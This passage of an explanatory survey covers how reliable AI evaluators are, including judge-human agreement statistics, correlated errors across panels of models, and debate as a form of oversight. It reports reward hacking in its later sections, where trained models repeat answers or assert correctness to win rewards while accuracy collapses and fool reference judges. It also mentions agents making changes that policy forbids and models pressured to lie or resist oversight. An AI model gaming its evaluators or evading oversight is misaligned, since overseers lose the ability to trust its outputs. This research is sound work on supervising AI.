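| AI judge with the company's policy document | 62.2% | 37.8% | 0.0% |
| Rule that checks for unexpected database changes | 76.6% | 21.6% | 1.9% |

The people mostly sided with the benchmark, although its scoring also contained errors. A judge that passed every episode would have matched the human labels 56.8 percent of the time, and the AI judge matched them only slightly more often.

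The AI judge passed all 11 episodes in the sample in which the agent changed a record that the policy prohibited it from changing. In one of these, the agent cancelled a reservation at the customer's request, although the policy did not allow it, and the conversation ended politely. The rule in the last row of the table caught all 11 by comparing whether the task required a change with whether one had happened. The rule doesn't need a language model, but somebody has to specify in advance which requests require a change.

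A stronger AI judge did better, but its results depended on whether it had the policy document. Without the document, GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the human labels on task correctness in 73.7 percent of episodes and passed six of the 11 forbidden changes. With the document, it caught all 11, but it also failed 40 of the 55 episodes that people had judged correct in every respect, and its agreement on task correctness fell to 58.0 percent. Getting the same verdicts from either version on a second run would not have revealed these problems.

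The human labels have limits too. The two raters were Im and a colleague at the same organisation. They settled disagreements by discussion, but the main comparisons held when Im counted only the labels they had agreed on independently.

The two annotators found it hardest to agree on whether the agent had complied with policy. They gave the same label on 65 percent of episodes, then met to clarify the criterion and labelled this question again. Raw agreement rose to 74.2 percent, but kappa was only 0.306, partly because both now answered "compliant" more often, which raised chance agreement. No automatic evaluator did better on this question than a baseline that always answers "compliant". When two careful people with the same policy document disagree this often, an evaluator's low score against their labels could be due to a poor evaluator or to poor labels.

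### When people disagree with one another

Because people disagree with each other, researchers often compare AI–human agreement with human–human agreement rather than expecting a perfect match. If the first is at least as high as the second, they conclude that the AI is as good as a person. *MSI-Bench* (2026), a test of voice assistants in group conversations, reports a kappa of 0.63 between its AI judge and people, against 0.56 among the people, and concludes that the AI judge was statistically indistinguishable from another human rater. The human raters could read the AI judge's evidence before labelling, which may have shifted their labels towards its verdicts.

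A more general problem with this comparison is that studies often pool several people's ratings into one reference label, such as the median or the majority vote, and a pooled label is easier to agree with than a single person is. Pooling cancels out some individual mistakes, which makes the label more stable. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, a single person's grade had an alpha of 0.571, while the average of a panel's grades had an estimated reliability of 0.802 on a related measure.

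Suppose each rater gives the right verdict on 80 percent of yes-or-no questions, and their mistakes are independent. Two raters then agree 68 percent of the time. The majority of three raters is right 89.6 percent of the time, so a fourth rater of the same ability agrees with that majority 74 percent of the time. If the first three raters are people and the fourth is an AI, comparing 74 with 68 will make the AI seem to agree with people better than they agree with each other, although it is exactly as accurate as they are.

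He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, reanalysed three software engineering benchmarks to see how much this matters. They compared how well each AI judge and a held-out human agreed with a pooled label. For the human comparison, they set aside one person's ratings, pooled everyone else's, and measured that person's agreement with the pooled label. They repeated this for every person on the panel.

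One benchmark had 400 commit messages, the short notes in which programmers describe a change to code. Six people scored how well each message explained the reason for the change, from 0 to 4. On half of the messages, their scores differed by two points or more. These are the results for those 200 contested messages, with GPT-4 as the AI judge:

| Comparison | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 with the median of six people | 0.63 |
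| People with one another | 0.40 |
| One held-out person with the median of the other five | 0.57 |

GPT-4's figure is 0.24 higher than the human–human figure (before rounding), but only 0.06 higher than the held-out human's, a difference that is not statistically significant. On all 400 messages, the held-out human was slightly ahead, at 0.78 to GPT-4's 0.75. GPT-4 did much worse on a second question, how well the message described what had changed, with 0.41 against 0.65.

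Even the lead of 0.06 may be overstated because of how He and colleagues selected the contested messages. If two people answer yes or no and we keep only the cases where they disagree, their agreement on those cases is zero. Any third party must agree with one of them on every case, so it agrees with each of them half the time on average, even if it answers at random. The selection lowers the people's agreement with each other without lowering the third party's agreement with them, which makes the third party look better than people on the cases that people find hard to judge.

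He and colleagues checked for this by using three of the six people to select the contested messages and the other three to score GPT-4 and the held-out human. Averaged over every such split, GPT-4's lead fell to 0.03. In a direct comparison with individual raters, it kept a small but significant lead of 0.07. GPT-4 may therefore have been marginally better on these messages, but the original 0.24 does not measure how much better it was.

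Another benchmark, of short code summaries, shows the selection effect more clearly. On the most disputed summaries, GPT-4-turbo led the held-out human by 0.43 in judging whether the content was adequate. He et al. then put a human rater in the AI's place and selected summaries by how much the other two raters disagreed. The human rater also appeared to beat people, by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python. Under the same procedure, GPT-4-turbo's lead was smaller, at 0.26 for Java and 0.30 for Python.

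On all three benchmarks, the best AI judges from the original studies scored lower overall than the held-out human, although the difference was not significant on the smallest benchmark. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently score higher than those judges. Part of the reason may be that the judgments are matters of taste, such as whether a summary is concise, and a more capable model's judgments won't necessarily match those of a particular panel.

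AI judges sometimes agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), AI judges scored attempts to work out scientific laws, and five experts scored a sample of the same work. The AI judges were compared with individual experts rather than with a pooled expert label, which can make an AI judge's agreement look higher. Kappa between an AI judge and each expert ranged from 0.66 to 0.88, while kappa between pairs of experts ranged from 0.62 to 0.91.

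Similar average agreement can also hide poor performance on easy cases. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) used an AI judge to classify what happened to a model's claim after a user disputed it. With four categories, kappa was 0.52 between the AI judge and a person and 0.54 between two people, which suggests that the AI judge was about as reliable as a person. But on the cases where the two people agreed, the AI judge chose their label only 44.9 percent of the time. When the researchers reduced the four categories to whether the model kept or dropped its claim, the figure rose to 85.2 percent. The AI judge could make the broad distinction but not the fine one, which the two kappas did not show.

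Raters sometimes disagree because they must choose one verdict when more than one is reasonable. For example, the summary that gave the correct 40 percent but not the 4 patients in every 100 could reasonably pass or fail, and a rater limited to one verdict can't record that both seemed defensible. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* proposes asking raters for every verdict they consider reasonable. In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, AI judges chosen by their agreement with forced choices performed up to 31 percent worse than those chosen with the fuller ratings.

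### A test for replacing a human rater

None of these statistics comes with a threshold at which an AI evaluator is good enough. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) offers a rule for deciding when an AI may replace a human rater, also based on holding one person out.

At least three people label a sample of outputs. The researcher sets one person's labels aside and checks, for each output, whether the AI or that person matches more of the remaining people. A tie counts for both. The researcher then calculates the percentage of outputs on which the AI did at least as well as the person, and the percentage on which the person did at least as well as the AI.

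The AI beats that person if its percentage is significantly higher than the person's percentage minus an allowance. The allowance exists because human ratings cost more, so a slightly worse AI may still be the better choice. Calderon and colleagues set it at 20 percentage points for experts, 15 for trained raters and 10 for crowd workers. The researcher repeats the comparison for each person, correcting for multiple tests, and the AI passes if it beats at least half of the people.

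Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten datasets with six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method, but results varied within a single task. When rating images of skin lesions, every model they tried passed on questions about colour and struggled with questions about shape. An AI evaluator therefore needs to be tested separately on each criterion.

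The test assumes that the people's collective verdict can stand in for the truth. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for tasks with fixed categories, an AI that always gives the majority's verdict gets the best possible score. The test penalises an AI for finding an error that all the human raters missed and rewards it for making the same mistake. Methods that guarantee a minimum rate of agreement with people, by passing on doubtful cases, have the same limitation.

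The human raters also need to be good at the task. Calderon and colleagues warn that a researcher could make an AI pass the test by comparing it with weak raters, and they ask researchers to report how well the raters agreed with one another.

The allowance causes a less obvious problem when bad outputs are rare. Suppose three experts check 100 summaries, and all three accept the same 90 and reject the same 10. An AI evaluator accepts all 100. Whichever expert the researcher sets aside, the AI ties with that expert on 90 summaries and loses on 10. The AI therefore does at least as well as the expert on 90 percent of the summaries, and the expert does at least as well as the AI on 100 percent. With an allowance of 20 percentage points, the AI needs to score significantly above 80 percent to pass. Its 90 percent is high enough, so it passes against every expert despite catching none of the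 bad summaries. Calderon and colleagues provide an adjustment for unbalanced labels, and anyone using the test to look for rare failures should apply it.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) is a successor that handles this case better. It also drops the requirement that the same people label every output, which is rarely met when a large pool of raters each label a few. The test repeatedly draws a random sample of outputs with three human labels each, replaces one of the three with the AI's verdict, and measures how much Krippendorff's alpha changes. By default, replacement may increase disagreement by no more than 10 percent. The three experts above agree perfectly, so any added disagreement would exceed the limit. The AI that accepts everything would fail, because swapping it in would lower alpha from 1 to about 0.47.

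The test often needs only about 100 outputs with at least three labels each. When an AI was better than the human raters, the test accepted it 88 percent of the time in simulations with that many outputs, and 98 percent with 200. It accepted a worse AI less than 5 percent of the time. Tasks with only two possible verdicts, such as accept and reject, need more outputs, as do tasks with few labels per output.

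Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset with the standard prompt, and in 95 with the best prompt for each combination. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt, but on some datasets no model passed. One set of images had independent correct labels, which made it possible to check the test itself. On that set, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

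A pass still means little if the human raters barely agree. In the simulations, an AI that answered at random began to pass when alpha among the humans fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2.

### Same verdict, different reasons

An AI evaluator and a person can agree on a verdict without noticing the same things. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) looked at both the verdicts and the reasons. They built 904 scenarios that put language models under pressure to lie, manipulate or resist oversight, and used Claude Opus 4.5 to score the models' behaviour from 1 to 5. To validate the AI judge, they had five people score each of 50 conversations on the same scale.

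The AI's scores matched the average human scores well, with a correlation of 0.84 and a difference of at most one point on 84 percent of the conversations. The people also agreed reasonably well among themselves, with an alpha of 0.73.

Each scenario came with a list of specific good and bad behaviours, and both the people and the AI judge marked the ones they saw. Petrova and Burden compared the AI's selections with those of the human majority using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if the AI marks most of what the people marked and little else. F1 was 0.69 for good behaviours and 0.11 for bad ones. The AI judge and the people often agreed that a model had behaved badly but marked different bad behaviours.

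The sample contained only eight clear failures, so the 0.11 may rest on few cases. Petrova and Burden also suggest that unclear definitions or the design of the rating page may have contributed. But if the difference is real, a high correlation on these 50 conversations gives weaker support for using the AI judge on other conversations. Suppose an editor and an AI evaluator both reject the summary that claims a 60 percent fall in strokes, the editor because the figure is wrong and the AI because the summary reads like an advertisement. They agree on this summary, but the AI will accept one that gives a wrong figure in sober prose.

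## When evaluators agree and are all wrong

An editor who doesn't want to depend on two AI evaluators can ask seven more and go with the majority. The Marquis de Condorcet published the argument for doing this in 1785, and it is now called the jury theorem. If the members of a jury vote independently on a yes-or-no question, and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100 percent as the jury grows.

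Suppose each judge is right on 70 percent of cases and the judges err independently. A majority of three is right 78 percent of the time, a majority of nine 90 percent, and a majority of twenty-five 98 percent. Larger panels do better because independent judges seldom err on the same case, so the others usually outvote whoever is wrong. If nine judges always err on the same cases, their majority is right 70 percent of the time, the same as a single judge.

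AI judges may not be independent even if they never see each other's verdicts. They may have learned the same misconception from similar training text, or the same phrase may mislead them all. The summary claiming that a drug cut strokes by 60 percent could be such a case, because 60 percent is a real figure in the trial (the share of the risk that remains). If each of nine judges has a 60 percent chance of accepting that summary, a majority will accept it 73 percent of the time even if their votes are independent, so in such a case the editor would do better to ask one judge than nine.

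### Nine judges, about two votes

To measure how far a panel falls short of independence, researchers can list each judge's results, writing 1 for every case it got wrong and 0 for every case it got right. The correlation between two such lists is 0 if the judges' errors are unrelated and 1 if they err on exactly the same cases. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ,

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

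The formula comes from survey research, where a pollster learns less from ten interviews on one street than from ten across a city. Nine judges count as nine independent votes if φ is 0 and as one vote if φ is 1.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences from the MNLI dataset and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or left it open. The reference label was the majority verdict of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. With the same correlation, five models would be equivalent to 1.95 votes, and a panel of any size would stay below 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

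Kohli also simulated a panel of independent judges. The simulation gave each judge the error rates it had shown on items of similar difficulty but drew its votes separately from the others'.

| Task | Effective votes | Panel majority | Best single judge | Simulated independent panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI: relation between two sentences | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI: the same task, other sentences | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
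| AlphaNLI: the likelier of two explanations | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench: the better of two AI answers | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The full panel beat its best member only on MNLI, by 0.2 points, which is within the noise. The other eight judges therefore added little to the best one. But a supervisor would need reference labels to know which judge was best, and one picked without them might be less accurate than the panel. For six of the nine judges, removing that judge alone raised the panel's accuracy on MNLI.

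Unanimity was some evidence that a verdict was correct. All nine models gave the same verdict on 319 of the MNLI items, and they were right on 90.9 percent of these, compared with 63.1 percent of the items on which at least one model dissented. The other 29 unanimous verdicts were wrong. Kohli calculates that independent judges of the same ability would be wrong in about 0.02 percent of their unanimous verdicts, which rounds to zero errors in 319.

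A supervisor can weight judges' votes differently to account for some being better than others or near-copies, but this helped only a little in Kohli's tests. Weighting each judge by its accuracy, which requires reference labels, raised the MNLI score from 72.0 to 72.2 percent. The Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's error rates from the votes alone, lowered it to 70.7 because it treats agreement as a sign of reliability even when the judges share a mistake. These two methods never closed more than 11 percent of the gap between the real panel and the independent one. A third method, which chose weights to cancel out correlated errors, closed 21 percent of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority on AlphaNLI. No set of weights can produce a rejection if all nine judges accept the wrong figure.

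Changing the instructions didn't help either. Rewording the prompt or reversing the order of the options left the number of effective votes almost unchanged, and asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456.

The study's main weakness is its reference label. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, and at least 80 percent of the human raters chose the same answer on only 179 of the 1,000 MNLI items. All nine models missed the majority label on 51 items, but on 22 of those, fewer than half the raters had chosen that label. In some of the "errors", therefore, the models gave an answer that a large minority of people also chose. Ambiguity also affects panels of people. Ten labels drawn at random from the human raters were worth only 4.0 to 5.8 votes, depending on the dataset.

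Ambiguity does not explain the whole result. On the 179 clearer items, the nine models were still worth only 2.67 votes. They were worth 1.99 on RewardBench, whose reference labels do not come from a vote among raters.

### How many mistakes a second evaluator exposes

A supervisor who uses two evaluators usually wants to know how likely the weaker one is to object when the better one accepts a false claim, which is more specific than the number of effective votes. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) shows how to calculate this probability from three numbers: the shares of false claims that each evaluator accepts, p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors on those claims, ρ.

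If the errors are independent, both evaluators accept a false claim with probability p₁p₂. Correlation adds to this. By definition, the extra overlap (the covariance) equals ρ times the standard deviations of the two errors, and the standard deviation of an error that occurs with probability p is √(p(1−p)). The rate of false agreement, meaning that both accept the same false claim, is therefore

false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁))√(p₂(1−p₂))

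The share of errors exposed is the fraction of the more accurate evaluator's mistakes that the other one reveals by disagreeing:

share of errors exposed = 1 − false agreement / (the smaller of p₁ and p₂)

Suppose Evaluator A accepts 10 percent of false claims and Evaluator B accepts 5 percent. Out of 1,000 false claims, B accepts 50. If their errors are independent, A objects to 45 of those 50, exposing 90 percent of B's mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the share of false claims that both accept rises from 0.5 percent to about 2.5 percent, and A exposes only about half of B's mistakes. At a correlation of 0.69, the highest these error rates allow, A accepts every false claim that B accepts and so exposes none of B's mistakes.

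A and B have the same accuracy in all three cases, so a developer who tests each evaluator separately, as most validation studies do, would see no difference between a pair that catches nine mistakes in ten and one that catches half.

Gorbett and colleagues measured these quantities in 15 open-weight models, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, on five sets of true and false claims. They took each model's verdict on each claim both from its written answer and from a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict from the model's internal activity whether a claim is true. Different models' probes could in principle make more independent mistakes than their written answers, since two models could arrive at the same words by different internal routes.

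The probes reduced false agreement from 13.3 to 9.1 percent of false claims, after the researchers adjusted for the written answers' bias toward yes. Nearly all of the reduction came from better accuracy. The part of the formula that depends on correlation fell only from 4.0 to 3.7 points. On average, a second probe exposed only about 40 percent of the better probe's mistakes.

These were fixed claims from public datasets. A supervisor more often asks one model to check what another has written. Gorbett and colleagues did not test that setting, but they suggest that errors may be more correlated there.

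### Finding shared errors without reference labels

The formula needs reference labels, because counting accepted false claims requires knowing which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial substitute. Each evaluator is shown a claim and its opposite separately, such as "17 × 24 is more than 400" and "17 × 24 is at most 400". Exactly one is true, so an evaluator that accepts both has made a mistake, which a supervisor can detect without doing the arithmetic. If two evaluators each accept both claims, they have accepted the same false one.

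False agreement happens at least as often as this does. In an example from the paper, two evaluators see 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, both also accept the true claim. A supervisor without labels can be sure of those 6 shared errors.

The check misses the errors of evaluators that are consistently wrong. Suppose "more than 400" is true, but two evaluators both reject it and accept "at most 400". Neither has contradicted itself, so their verdicts have the same form as two correct ones. Gorbett and colleagues call this a shared flip. They prove that no one can tell from the verdicts alone how common shared flips are, because the same verdicts would be correct if the other claim were true.

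In the experiments, after the adjustment for yes-saying, contradictions accounted for 30 to 78 percent of the false agreement between written answers, depending on the dataset. For probes trained on both claims of each pair, they accounted for 5 to 77 percent. Training an evaluator to be consistent makes checking for contradictions less useful, because the evaluator stops contradicting itself but can still make mistakes.

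The editor would also have to pair each claim with its negation, for example "The drug cut strokes by 60 percent" with "The drug did not cut strokes by 60 percent". Pairing the first claim with "The drug cut strokes by 50 percent" wouldn't work, because both are false and an evaluator could reject one, accept the other and pass the check.

The evaluators' confidence can help the editor find which accepted summaries contain shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues found that 23 percent of the jointly accepted claims were false in the tenth on which the probes were least sure, compared with 10 percent of all jointly accepted claims. The least confident acceptances are therefore a better place to start checking than a random sample, but checking them won't find mistakes that both evaluators make confidently.

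### More capable models, more similar mistakes

Better evaluators make fewer mistakes, but the mistakes that remain appear to overlap more, so the problem may not fade as models improve.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice exam questions. On the Helm leaderboard, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33 percent. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the rate was 42 percent, against 13 percent for random choice. When both models were wrong, more accurate models were more likely to choose the same answer, even after the researchers accounted for shared developers and, where they had the data, shared architecture and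 size.

Random choice is a weak baseline because exam writers try to make some wrong options tempting, and people would also tend to choose those. Errors in the answer key could also explain why more accurate models appear to share more mistakes. If the key is wrong, the most capable models will agree on the correct answer and the researchers will count it as a shared mistake.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. They adjusted for how often two models would agree by chance given their accuracy, and used the probability each model assigned to every option as well as its final choice. They sorted 130 models into five groups by capability and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with capability on both benchmarks. Models were only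 slightly more similar on harder questions than on easy ones, so question difficulty probably doesn't explain the rise. The models in both studies are now old, and neither study establishes why the mistakes converge.

Shared mistakes also distort grades. Kim and colleagues took the most accurate model from each developer as a judge and used its answers as the answer key for the others. In an invented example, the judge gets 80 of 100 questions right and a weaker model gets 60. Both are right on 55 questions and both are wrong on 15, and they choose the same wrong answer on 9 of those 15. The judge marks the weaker model correct on 55 + 9 = 64 questions, 4 more than it got right. The judge can also mark a correct answer wrong when its own answer is wrong. A model better than the judge loses more credit this way than it gains from shared mistakes.

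Kim and colleagues found that every judge they examined overrated models weaker than itself and underrated stronger ones. The overrating was greatest for models from the judge's own developer or family.

Goel and colleagues ran a more realistic test, in which nine models marked the free-text answers of 39 models as right or wrong without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as right, and 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the same questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41 percent and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51 percent. Across all nine judges, models whose mistakes resembled the judge's got higher marks than their accuracy explained. This pattern was weaker for the larger judges within a family, but it did not disappear. It is a correlation, and they note that proving causation would require making a model less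 similar to its judge without making it less capable.

### Judges from different developers

The usual advice is to choose evaluators from different developers. Both sets of results on grading support this as a guard against a judge's tendency to score related models higher. But it does much less than one would expect to make the evaluators' errors independent.

In Kohli's panel, the average correlation between models from different families was 0.389, compared with about 0.436 for the two pairs from the same family. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different families: Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60), GPT-4o with Claude (0.59), and Mistral Large 3 with DeepSeek-V3 (0.56). A panel of the best judge from each of the seven families was worth 1.93 votes, less than the average seven-judge panel drawn from all nine judges. Kim and colleagues found two models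 from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, that gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions both got wrong. They knew of no public connection between the two.

Gorbett and colleagues found a larger drop in correlation across families, from 0.36 to 0.26 with one type of probe. But false agreement fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent with that probe, and it rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent with another type. This is partly because correlation accounted for only about half of the false agreement in their data. The rest came from the evaluators' individual error rates, which switching developers doesn't necessarily improve.

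Their formula shows that a less accurate replacement can remove most of the benefit. If the evaluators that accept 10 and 5 percent of false claims have errors with a correlation of 0.36, they falsely agree on 2.9 percent of false claims. Replacing the weaker one with an equally accurate model from another developer, with a correlation of 0.26, would reduce this to 2.2 percent, a worthwhile gain. But if the replacement accepts 15 percent of false claims, false agreement falls only to 2.8 percent at the same correlation.

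The first replacement reduces false agreement by almost a quarter, so less correlated evaluators are still worth looking for despite the average result from Gorbett and colleagues. When both evaluators are accurate, p₁p₂ is tiny and correlation accounts for most of the remaining false agreement. But a developer's name is a poor guide to correlation. Correlations in Kohli's panel ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, and false agreement between pairs in the other study ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent. A supervisor can find a good pair only by testing candidates on labelled cases like the ones they will judge and counting the errors they share.

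A different kind of model might make different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested this in September and October 2026. A rubric judge scores an output on a list of criteria, such as whether an essay's grammar is good or a chatbot's reply is relevant. Language models usually reason in words before they give a score, whereas a decision model returns only a probability for each permitted answer. The study compared two decision models, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three fast language models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. All five judged the same 5,003 combinations of output and criterion, which humans had already judged.

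The decision models were often about as accurate as the language models, at a small fraction of the cost. But the two kinds of judge made many of the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch took each decision model's 12 most confident errors on each of seven sets of outputs graded on a scale. The language models repeated 96.0 percent of Jev's confident errors and 86.5 percent of the Decider's. The researchers estimated that independent errors would have matched about half the time in both cases, based on how often each language model gave the same wrong score to other outputs with the same criterion and human label. More expensive models from the same three developers also repeated most of the errors. No jury of judges was significantly more accurate than its best member.

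Some of these shared errors may come from the instructions. The AI judges used rubrics that the researchers had adapted, while the human raters had followed each benchmark's original instructions and perhaps some unwritten conventions. On one set of essays by English learners, people gave one of the top two scores 36 percent of the time, while Jev and the language models each did so at most about 4 percent of the time. Among outputs with several human raters, most of Jev's confident errors were on those the raters had disagreed about. If the judges are all applying a vague criterion more strictly than people do, the criterion needs rewriting.

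Evaluators may also make the same mistakes because they share training. The Decider's developers built it on a Qwen language model, and their training code uses a model from the same family as GPT-5.6 Luna to label some of the data. A company can therefore sell a new type of evaluator that learned some of its judgments from the evaluators it is meant to check.

### Training a model against a group of evaluators

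So far the outputs have been fixed, so the evaluators' shared errors have affected only the outputs that happened to trigger them. During training, however, the model adjusts its outputs to get higher scores. If all the evaluators overrate some feature, the model can learn to produce it everywhere, and an error that was rare in testing becomes common.

When a model exploits a reward model's weaknesses in this way, researchers call it reward hacking. An obvious defence is to train against several reward models at once, in the hope that an output that fools one will not fool the rest. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this at Google in *Helping or Herding?*, using groups of five small reward models. In some groups, each model had separate initial training on general text. In others, the five shared that training and differed only in a random element of their later training on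 human preferences.

Groups of reward models worked better than single ones, and groups whose members had separate initial training worked best. In one test, the reward models chose the best of many candidate summaries, and a larger evaluator compared that summary with an ordinary one. The evaluator rated the chosen summary higher 85.3 percent of the time when a single reward model chose it, 87.3 percent when the choice came from a group whose members shared their initial training, and 90 percent when the members had been trained separately from the start.

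Even the best groups of reward models shared some biases, and the models trained on their scores learned to exploit them. Lists appeared in about 8 percent of the answers that human raters had compared, and raters didn't favour them. After training, about half of the assistant's answers contained one. Training for general quality doubled the length of summaries. Training for factual accuracy made them shorter and removed their numbers, presumably because a summary without figures can't get a figure wrong. In each case, every reward model in the group gave the outputs high scores. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training had made the outputs so unlike the human-rated examples that all five reward models scored them wrongly in the same way.

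Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain mathematically why a group can't remove such errors. Treat each evaluator's score as the true quality of the output, plus an error that all the evaluators share, plus an error of its own. Averaging the scores of J evaluators with independent errors of their own leaves

variance of the average error = variance of the shared error + (variance of the individual errors) / J

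If the shared error has a variance of 1 and each evaluator's individual error has a variance of 4, a single evaluator's total error variance is 5. Averaging the scores of five evaluators reduces it to 1.8, and averaging a hundred reduces it to 1.04, but no number of evaluators can bring it below 1. Disagreement between the evaluators depends only on their individual errors, so it can't be used to estimate the shared error. No analysis of the scores alone can recover the shared error either, because if every evaluator adds two points for a list, the scores are the same as they would be if lists really were two points better. Distinguishing the two cases requires evidence from outside the group.

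The more outputs a developer searches through, the more the winning score is likely to exaggerate the output's quality. Under Afrin and Shihab's assumptions, the average exaggeration for the best of K candidates is at most √(2v ln K), where v measures the spread of the averaged error. This limit grows slowly with K. Searching 1,000 candidates instead of 32 raises it by about 40 percent. If training on the scores keeps changing what a model produces, the guarantee holds only if the evaluators stay accurate on the new outputs.

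Their experiment with real evaluators shows a modest benefit from groups. Evaluators picked the best of up to 32 answers to school mathematics problems. Five together picked a correct answer about 3 percentage points more often than one alone, and, as in Kohli's study, no weighting scheme reliably beat a plain average. The model that wrote the answers solved only 3 percent of the problems, so the size of the gain may not carry over to stronger models. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for training. As a group with a shared bias grows, the trained model settles on whatever that bias rewards.

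In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) saw evaluators from four different families agree and all be wrong. They trained a small Qwen model on school mathematics problems without giving the evaluators the answers. The reward was the probability an evaluator gave to "yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. When the model acted as its own evaluator, accuracy at first rose from about 30 percent to more than 90, almost exactly as it did when they trained the model on the real answers.

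When Rentschler and Roberts continued the training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had begun to repeat its final answer many times or to assert that "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". They then added evaluators from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families and averaged the four scores. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed because the model had found empty arguments that most of the evaluators accepted.

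All four evaluators were small, and a stronger one is harder to exploit. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared training with a weaker evaluator, GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, on medical and science questions. A separate panel of AI models checked the improvements each evaluator credited during training. With the stronger evaluator, the panel rejected 15 to 28 percent of these improvements, with no upward trend. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that with a weak medical evaluator, the share of wrongly credited improvements grew from 39 to 65 percent.

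The panel also consisted of AI models, so these figures leave out any error it shared with the evaluator. *Checking the Checkers* also describes experiments in which models trained against judges that reason before grading fooled the separate AI judge that the researchers used as their reference. A developer who looked only at the reference judge's scores would have concluded that the training had succeeded.

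Rentschler and Roberts got much better results by adding a little outside evidence. In another version of the experiment, with the model again evaluating itself, they gave the evaluator the correct answer for a fraction of the problems. Accuracy stayed stable throughout the longer training when 10 percent of the problems had known answers, and declined slightly but did not collapse when only 1 percent did. Correct answers are easy to obtain in school mathematics, while a developer training a model to write medical summaries would have to pay experts for them. Still, experts could supply answers for 1 percent of the problems in many tasks where they could never check every output.

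## Debate and joint resolution between AI experts

When two evaluators disagree and the supervisor can't tell which is right, the supervisor can set up a debate, in which two AI models argue for opposing answers before a judge. Alternatively, the models can try to resolve their disagreement and give the judge a single answer.

### How a debate works

Irving and colleagues described the debate procedure in 2018. Two debaters each answer a question, then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit, and a judge picks the winner. Only one debater can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

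In a debate about the summary of the stroke trial, Alice might defend the 60 percent figure, and Bob would reply that it is the share of the risk that remained. The editor could then check Bob's objection even without having noticed the mistake independently.

A debate covers only a small part of what the two sides could say, because each statement answers the one before it. In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice recommends Alaska for a vacation and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge sees only this line of argument out of a very large number of possible ones, and doesn't hear, for example, how the beaches compare. If Alice now switches to Hawaii, she loses, because she has failed to defend Alaska.

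Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI model argues for one answer to a judge. The comparison shows what an opponent adds, but the result depends on who chooses the consultant's answer. In some experiments, researchers assign the answer, which is wrong half the time. In "open" consultancy, the model argues for its own answer.

### The argument for debate

Irving and colleagues' argument has two main premises. One is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so an honest debater can expose the flaw in a dishonest argument. The other is that the judge can follow the exchange to the decisive point and rule on it correctly. If both are true, a debater who defends a false answer should expect to lose, so honesty is the best strategy. Judges can strengthen the incentive to be honest by automatically voting against anyone they catch in a lie, although *Debate Helps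 Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), which reports an experiment with human judges, dropped that rule.

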